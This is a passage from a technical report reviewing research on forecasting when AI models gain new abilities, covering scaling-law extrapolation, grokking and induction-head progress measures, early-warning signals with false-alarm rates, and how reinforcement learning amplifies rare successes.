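where ξ, K and κ are numbers to fit for each k. On school mathematics problems, these numbers settled down even when the fit used only checkpoints with 1/100,000 of the target's compute. However, the forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other formulas. On harder competition problems, κ settled only within a factor of about 100. The formula also contains no compute, so for a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster has to predict G first.

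### Forecasting an ability that no small model has

A developer may have only models that score at the level of chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave such models extra training on examples of the task. With this fine-tuning, the ability appeared in weaker models, which have a higher pre-training loss, and more examples moved the starting point further. In simpler notation than theirs, they fitted

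E(D) = a + b(ln D)^c

where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise after fine-tuning on D examples. Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted this to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict where improvement would start from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than that point required on MMLU's exam questions, and 3.9 times less on school mathematics. The figure was only 2.3 times less for judging grammar and 1.9 times less for common-sense questions. Forecasts from still weaker checkpoints failed. In school mathematics, one forecast also failed even though forecasts from a weaker and a stronger checkpoint succeeded.

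They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is fairly generous. By their conversion for Meta's Llama 2 models, reducing the loss by 0.15 takes an increase from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters, although smaller models need a smaller increase. Forecasting only as far as four times the compute may also be too short a range to help. The largest GPT-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, so a developer with only the smaller model would have had no warning.

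The Llama 2 conversion comes from a forecast on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of them, and the one with 70 billion solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that real improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on. They also doubt that fine-tuning will work as well for tasks that combine many skills. For a dangerous task, the method requires deliberately training a model to do it.

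In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the task easier instead of changing the model. They showed the model the beginning of a solution, or a solution with some words hidden, or they mixed its word choices with those of a stronger "teacher" model. More help raised scores in much the same way as more compute, so they fitted one S-shaped curve to both, with a term for the amount of help and another for the logarithm of compute. They then set the help to zero to forecast scores on the real test.

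In the clearest backtest, the small models had at most 1/1,000 of the target model's compute and scored close to zero on school mathematics problems without help. The curve predicted the target's score of 25.9% to within three percentage points, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

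This is the most promising result for abilities that small models lack, but it is a backtest. The clearest case relied on a teacher that could see the solutions, and someone forecasting a new kind of attack may have no solution to give it. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, which are the ones that would reveal false alarms. Prediction in those cases is trivial, according to van Adrichem and colleagues.

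### How often the curves fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed the pattern many researchers assume, in which a task's score follows a straight line once the pre-training loss has been transformed in a simple way. On the others, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend or rose suddenly. The curves were fitted to known results, which is easier than predicting the scores of a larger model.

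The 39% figure does not mean that 61% of all forecasts will fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that a sigmoid fits the tasks on which performance rose suddenly, and most forecasters of benchmark scores already use one. Most dangerous tasks also require a model to write out a solution, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks did.

Small differences in testing can also create or remove a trend. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose smoothly in one research group's tests and changed direction in another's, although both groups had trained their models on the same text. Their tests differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer that changes its test between two models may therefore mistake the effect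 of the new test for progress.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can describe all these patterns. It instead uses a neural network, trained on the results of many open models, to predict later scores from earlier ones. On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. But the network relies on patterns in the earlier scores, so it has very little information to use when those scores are all zero.

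Some of the errors in these predictions arise because the small models were poorly trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss follows a predictable curve even in models with 4 million parameters, if researchers search thoroughly for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size was not enough to fit a reliable curve. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings are easier to find for larger models. At 134 million parameters, 28% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 8% at 4 million. If researchers try equally few combinations at every size, the smallest models will fall furthest short of their best possible loss, and improvement with size will look steeper than it is.

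Even careful tuning did not make long-range forecasts reliable. Curves fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. At larger sizes, curves fitted to separate samples of training runs disagreed, because each gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss, the part that remains at any scale. In one comparison of two network designs, which design was predicted to do better at large scale depended on whether the curves used a separate irreducible loss for each design or a shared one.

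Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the pattern that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities. This is enough to choose the better of two designs, but they do not claim that loss predicts when an ability will appear. They also warn that the pattern does not hold when the training data change, as they often do from one commercial model to the next.

### Training after pre-training

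In 2023, a forecaster could mostly ignore what happened after pre-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after its final training with human feedback. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes, has since become central to improving complex reasoning, so a forecast now has to account for the compute used in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

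Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pre-training and reinforcement learning interact in chess, where a computer can check the answers to puzzles. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pre-training loss predicted the final success rate well. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

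So forecasts from smaller models can stay accurate after the additional training stage if the developer keeps its method fixed. The backtests by van Adrichem and colleagues support this, since they include four families of models that had already been through such training. But Shen and colleagues excluded the hardest of their five groups of puzzles from their averages because the models rarely solved those puzzles. OpenAI also excluded its hardest problems. In both cases, the excluded problems are the ones most like a dangerous task that no model can yet do.

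So far, forecasts of reinforcement learning itself extend only a short way beyond the fitted data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to twice the compute in the fitted data, and more variable ones for programming and planning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a formula to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extends it to a model with 72 billion, but the formula predicts loss, not success rate.

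A change of training method is a bigger problem than a short range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that performance levels off at different ceilings under different methods, and that a method that leads with little compute can fall behind with more. If the model that succeeds once in 100 attempts was trained with an old method and the one that succeeds once in ten was trained with a new one, the two results lie on different curves. The developer would then need to train smaller models with the new method to get a trend it could extend.

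## Grokking and other sudden gains within a training run

Developers can extrapolate from smaller models to forecast a model's abilities at the end of a training run. During the run, they can also test the model at each checkpoint, but even if it fails every test, an ability may still appear late and quickly. Researchers studying the training of small networks have therefore looked for *progress measures*, quantities that change steadily while the success rate stays flat.

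### The delay in grokking

The grokking network of Power and colleagues learned division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. The researchers trained it on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 is one more than 4. As in a Sudoku, the network had to work out the missing half of the table from the half it had.

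The network took about a thousand times as long to learn the unseen half of the equations as to fit the half it was trained on. Its loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, so anyone extending that trend would have predicted that the network would never generalise.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise rose by 40% to 50% for each percentage point of data removed when the network had 25% to 30% of all the equations. At that rate, cutting the data from 30% to 25% would make the median time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed, so it can't be used to predict the delay.

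Some networks did not generalise in the training time that Power and colleagues allowed. Networks learning the operation x³ + xy² + y failed to do so even when trained on 95% of the equations. A tester who saw only the scores could not have told such a network from one that was about to grok.

### A mechanism that forms before the score rises

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small network that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network was a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but had only one layer. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It adds a and b as follows:

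1. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
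4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and favours the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would not separate the correct answer well from wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the method. The researchers could then measure how much of the method was present earlier in training.

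They defined two progress measures. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit, the part of the network that does the trigonometry, forms. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed from the output. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for sums it had memorised. The two measures divide training into three phases, which the next table gives in epochs, or passes through the training examples.

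| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The sudden improvement on unseen sums came in the last phase, after the circuit had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the timing to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The circuit solves the sums with smaller parameters than memorisation requires, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok.

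The excluded loss was therefore rising for thousands of epochs before the test score changed. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate it only because they already knew the five frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also had no rule for how complete the circuit must be before the score jumps, so they could not have predicted when it would jump.

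### Hidden progress on a problem with no partial credit

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found a progress measure without first reverse-engineering a trained network. They trained networks on random strings of, for example, 50 zeros and ones to determine whether a few secret positions, say three, contained an even or odd number of ones. A network that relies on only two of the three positions is right half the time, the same as guessing, so the score doesn't reflect partial progress.

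The networks did no better than guessing for a long time, then quickly reached perfect accuracy. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials, whereas a blind search for the secret positions would have produced a few by luck. They showed mathematically that, in many cases, from the first step the average training signal is slightly different for the secret positions. Training slowly amplifies this difference.

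Barak and colleagues used the theory to find a simple progress measure, the largest change in any of the network's input weights since the start of training. It rose during the plateau, and a tester could use it to tell a network that was learning the task from one training on noise, without knowing the secret positions. But finding the measure required a theory of how networks solve this kind of problem, and no one has such a theory for hacking or biology.

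They also proved that a simplified network's error can stay near chance until training is almost complete. For n input positions, k of them secret, the share of training time left once the error falls below 49% is at most of the order of (n/k)^(1 − k/2). With four secret positions among 400, that is 100^(−1), or about 1%, apart from a constant factor. A developer who waited for the success rate to rise slightly above chance would have almost no time left.

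### How induction heads form

Language models also gain some abilities suddenly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines one that appears early in training. An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Marlow Quince" and "Marlow" appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Quince" next.

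The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first, a *previous-token head*, adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second searches for a token whose record matches the current token. In the example, it finds "Quince", whose record contains "Marlow", and copies it. Because this works for any pair of words, the model can continue names and phrases that were not in its training data.

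Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, whatever their size, induction heads formed abruptly, and the model's ability to use earlier text improved sharply at the same time. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability, which is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happened together.

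Later experiments support the connection. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network first chose at random between the two labels in its prompt, then jumped to 99.99% accuracy as its induction circuits formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small network to 19 quantities. Three of them make up an induction head, and these three produced the drop in loss. Training only those three led to much the same result.

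### Predicting the moment from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings largely determine when these heads form. One is the batch size B, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its parameters. The other is the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before the heads appear is roughly

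U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads would form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of text. With 512 such sequences, they would form after about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, so a forecaster must be clear about whether a chart shows updates or tokens.

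Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the constants from training runs of this kind, so the correlation shows a good fit but doesn't test the predictions on new runs. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to the timing, so a developer could learn when this ability will appear from a very small model.

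Whether the heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens completed such a recurrence, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. A modest change in the data can therefore determine whether an ability appears, as the experiment with invented biographies also suggested.

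The equation may not apply to other abilities, or even to other versions of this one. Aoyama and colleagues note that Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect on an artificial recall task, where longer contexts delayed the ability. They suggest that longer contexts contain more repetition to learn from but also more distractors, and that the balance depends on the task.

### A forecast for each training run

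The equation gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, although runs with different random seeds reach the jump at different times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict these differences. The paper is a single-author preprint about one ability in small models, but Howe stated forecasts in advance and counted the false alarms, which earlier work on warning signs mostly did not do.

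Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Each learned to copy repeated patterns at some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting rule raised an alarm when a previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, reached a set strength. The table compares this signal with two others.

| Signal | Rank correlation with time of emergence | Median warning |
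|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best threshold on the training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early rise in copying itself | −0.03 | – |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a signal puts the runs in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the right one. The loss rule did as well as the previous-token head on this measure, but it had almost no value as a warning because it detected the jump as it was happening, and in at least one run 25 steps late. A forecasting method therefore needs separate scores for accuracy and for how far ahead it warns.

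The last row of the table matters most for interpreting early success rates. Copying improved slightly before it jumped, but the networks with the strongest early improvement did not jump first. With only 30 runs, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.3, so early improvement could still be weakly related to the timing of the jump. The result also covers only timing within nearly identical runs, so it does not show that a rise from 1% to 10% between two generations of models is uninformative.

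The value of the precursor is easy to overstate, because the times of emergence differed by a factor of only 1.31. Even without the precursor, someone who had trained a few of these networks could have guessed that the next one would jump within a range of 1,750 steps. The precursor narrowed this range to about 300 steps, and all 15 of Howe's held-out test runs jumped within their predicted intervals.

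Howe then tested the rule unchanged under new conditions. It was right in all ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump, so assuming a fixed gap of 975 steps would have failed in those runs.

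Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to emergence. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore predict a jump at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. This proportional rule held for all five runs in a further test with a different learning rate. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the 84%.

### Alarms that come from something else

Howe measured false alarms using networks that would never gain the ability. Ten were trained on the same language without any repeated patterns, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction circuit. The precursor did not reach the alarm level in any of them.

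In the first language, though, a previous-token head was useful for little except copying. Howe therefore built a second language in which knowing the previous token also helped to predict ordinary text. The rule raised a false alarm in each of ten networks that could not learn to copy, because the head had formed to help predict ordinary text.

The solution was to raise an alarm only when the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying were present in the same test. In the second language, this combined rule raised no false alarms in ten blocked networks and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Early success in copying did not indicate the timing by itself, but it helped to confirm the circuit's function.

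The appropriate rule raised no false alarms in the study's 33 blocked networks, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9%. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem for a precursor of a dangerous ability. For example, a circuit that helps a model find flaws in software would form in any model that learns to repair software, even one that could never carry out an attack.

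### Warning signs without a known mechanism

Howe's method requires someone to know the precursor beforehand. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for an early sign of grokking that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The combinations for which the training loss oscillated strongly during the first 400 steps were broadly the ones for which the model had generalised by step 10,000.

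This sign is easy to check and appears very early, but it indicates only whether grokking is likely, not when it will happen. Notsawo and colleagues also observed that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) derives early-warning indicators for four kinds of sudden transition. According to Howe, it does not report how far ahead the indicators warn or how often they raise false alarms.

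In Howe's earlier grokking experiments, one measure that did not use the correct answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs, it raised false alarms on networks that never generalised, and it turned out to respond largely to changes the experimenter had made to the training. Another signal, the overall size of the network's parameters, gave useful warnings, but its median warning fell to zero when an experiment held that size fixed.

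On one set of arithmetic tasks, no warning rule kept false alarms down to 5%. Some networks had formed the complete structure for the task but were still blocked from gaining the ability, and these showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their sudden gains. General warning signs may still be possible, but most of those tested this strictly have failed, and the successful forecasts all relied on some knowledge of the mechanism.

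### Evidence from larger models

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules. They also found ways to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where it normally occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes both results to the size of the parameters at the start of training. The experiments show that grokking can happen on ordinary data, but not that it happens when a company trains a model in the usual way.

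Large language models see most of their training text about once, whereas grokking networks see a small set of examples thousands of times. A long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is therefore less likely in language models. But a gain can be sudden without that delay. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test losses disappeared, and both losses fell sharply together at some point in training.

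Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report the most direct evidence of grokking in a larger model. They examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They sorted training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low level, then matched the texts with similar benchmark questions. Scores on those questions rose only after the loss had settled, and the delay was longer for harder material. They call this "local grokking", because the model as a whole did not grok.

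The sorting method weakens this evidence. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the step at which the model began to answer them consistently, so each group had to show a rise around that step. Having ten checkpoints also makes it hard to tell a sudden rise from a gradual one. The model was still learning from new text throughout, so the later gains may have come from that text rather than from a slow reorganisation of what it had already learned.

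Li and colleagues also propose a progress measure for models like OLMoE, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. As training continued, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through these subnetworks, and they report that this similarity closely tracked benchmark results. A developer could monitor the routes with almost no extra computation and without knowing the mechanism behind any ability. But the measure follows broad performance in a subject such as mathematics, so it would not reveal that a particular dangerous ability was about to appear.

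The best evidence that a specific precursor carries over comes from induction heads. Howe examined public checkpoints from three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, and found that previous-token heads appeared before copying in each. After 1 billion tokens, an OLMo 2 model had previous-token heads but could not yet copy. These checkpoints cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs because there is only one run for each combination of settings, and they are also far apart. Aoyama and colleagues point out that OLMo's first public checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

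A company training a frontier model would face the same limits. It has one run, no blocked copies on which to measure false alarms, and no known precursor for most of the abilities it worries about. Howe suggests that developers build a collection of blocked runs, for instance by leaving out the training data that an ability needs. They could do this with small models, but a small model may lack the ability for reasons other than the missing data, and the absence of an alarm would then be little evidence about the false alarm rate.

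Even a good precursor might not give much warning. If the warning came 84% of the way to emergence in a large run, which Howe does not claim, it would come around day 76 for an ability that emerged on day 90. Two weeks is enough time to pause the run and test more often, but probably not to build new security for the finished model.

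## How reinforcement learning turns rare successes into reliable ones

Joseph's rule of thumb about reinforcement learning is that raising a success rate from 10% to 70% is often easier than raising it from 0% to 10%. Developers use reinforcement learning mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests. The model attempts each task several times, the checker marks the attempts, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The success rate therefore affects how much the model can learn from its attempts.

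In GRPO, a widely used form of this training, a model might make 16 attempts at a task, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of the 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so the model shifts strongly towards whatever it did in the successful attempt. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

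If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. At a success rate of 1%, 15% of groups do, and at 0.01%, only about one in 600 does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that training with eight attempts per task can distinguish only nine success rates, from 0/8 to 8/8. If the model solves a task once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no successes, making the task look impossible.

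*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, which is usually the model before this training. But a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes in a review of the theory.

### Why the climb speeds up

The simplest case is a model that trains on one task and has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of success, θ. Its success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which changes with θ at the rate

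dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

Plain gradient ascent on p raises θ in proportion to this slope, so, in suitable units of time, dθ/dt = p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived similar equations for two tasks that share a parameter. Without the shared parameter, their equations reduce to this one. The time needed to go from one success rate to another is the difference between the values of

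−1/p + 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

at the two rates. This expression is −108.2 at 1%, −13.3 at 10% and 0 at 50%. The climb from 1% to 10% therefore takes about 95 units of time and the climb from 10% to 50% about 13, or 0.14 times as long.

If training divides the gradient by the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)), as GRPO does, the equation becomes dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^1.5. The two climbs then take about 14.4 and 5.3 units. A developer who has correct solutions can also train the model to imitate them. Schaul and colleagues show that imitation removes one factor of p, leaving dp/dt = p(1 − p)² in the one-task case.

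| Climb | Plain gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Imitating correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 14.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 14.4 | 92 |

The units differ between columns, so only times within the same column are comparable. With the plain gradient, someone who saw the success rate rise from 0.1% to 1% and expected the next tenfold rise to take as long would overestimate the time by a factor of almost ten. Joseph's rule holds in the first column if the starting rate is below about 4%, and in the second if it is below about 2.4%. Both ranges are wider than the range for any of the three growth curves. The last rise is slow in every column, so training a model to succeed half the time may be much quicker than making it reliable enough for a long operation.

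This illustration is not fitted to data. A real model has billions of parameters and trains on thousands of tasks that affect one another. Schaul and colleagues found that when tasks compete for shared parameters, learning one can hold back another until the first is nearly learned. In their simulations with eight tasks, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The difference between the first two columns may also matter little in practice. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports similar performance from dividing by the standard deviation for each task, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all.

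### Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

The calculation only works if the success rate starts above zero. If reinforcement learning can only make existing successes more frequent, a developer could find its limits by sampling the original model many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

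Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on each of ten tasks. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training makes it always succeed on six tasks and never on the other four, both numbers become 60%.

In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which would inflate pass@256. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these and had produced at least one sound solution for 24. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

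ProRL, a longer training method that researchers at NVIDIA published in 2025, is the best-known counterexample. Its developers used about 16,000 hours of processor time to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had learned solution strategies the original model did not have. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's authors, tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

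The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but it failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. Chance explains some of these differences. If a model's success rate on a question is one in 8,192 and it gets two rounds of 8,192 attempts, it will solve the question in only one of the rounds almost half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and here the losses were more than three times as common.

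Wu and colleagues did find some real expansion on three kinds of puzzle, where the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. One was BoxNet, where *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a similar gain for a 14-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised that model's pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On mathematics problems, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell.

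A higher pass@1024 does not prove that a model has learned a new strategy, since training may have made a very rare one more common. In the same experiments, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model. But 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

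The evidence is strongest for the kind of gain in the opening example. On a hard graph-colouring task, the original model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and the ProRL model in 96%, although both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. This is the relevant result for a developer who has measured a low but non-zero success rate, whether or not reinforcement learning can also create new abilities. That dispute matters more when every attempt has failed.

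### Tasks that rose from no observed successes

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA to study such cases. Its main puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so models could not have seen the solutions in pre-training. In the main experiment, a model had to write programs that accepted only tapes containing a particular sequence of colours. The researchers trained it on 742 puzzles and tested it on another 100.

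The starting model, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, or 12,800 attempts in total. Its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%. Sun and colleagues then tried three kinds of reward.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing all of a puzzle's tests, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with complete solutions below 0.01% |
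| The share of tests passed, then the all-or-nothing reward | Complete solutions below 1% for about 450 steps, then a jump to nearly 100% |

In the third run, rewarding partial credit got the model to solve a whole puzzle occasionally, and the all-or-nothing reward then made those solutions common. A 1,000-step run took about three days on 16 processors, so the flat stretch lasted roughly 32 hours. A tester who checked the model during that time would have had little reason to expect near-perfect scores within days.

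The one-task equation can produce a curve of this shape. Starting from 0.5%, the success rate takes 196 units of time to reach 10% and only 27 more to reach 90%, which looks like a plateau followed by a jump on a percentage chart. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts in each training step, so a rate of 0.5% would have given about four successes per step. By plotting such counts on a log scale, a developer can see whether success is already growing during the plateau.

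The score on the training puzzles themselves was flat and then jumped. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but a grokking network has already fitted its training examples before the jump.

The jump also occurred with a different model of 14 billion parameters and on other tasks. In one task, a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After the jump, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, up from nearly zero. It still almost always failed on a special kind of periodic motion. A model can therefore become able to solve some types of problems that its developer never included in the training.

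Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a complete solution. Practice on the right kind of easier puzzle could replace partial credit. The model nearly mastered the main task after practising recognising colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers.

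### Plateaus and smooth curves

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain why progress during training is sometimes smooth and sometimes sudden. They analysed a small transformer that could already carry out each step of a task and had to learn to chain the steps together. When the training problems covered a smooth range of lengths, success on the shorter ones made slightly longer ones learnable, and progress was steady. When there were large gaps between the lengths, progress stalled for long periods and then jumped. They saw both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

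A hypothetical model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 10-step tasks 11% of the time but 40-step tasks only once in about 7,500 attempts. If training on the 10-step tasks raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete 40-step tasks 13% of the time without having practised them. Training a model on many routine programming tasks could make a long computer intrusion possible in the same way.

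Large training runs with a wide mix of problems can produce very regular curves. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its average success rate on 1,000 others. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after C hours of processor time, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the time at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three runs with the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

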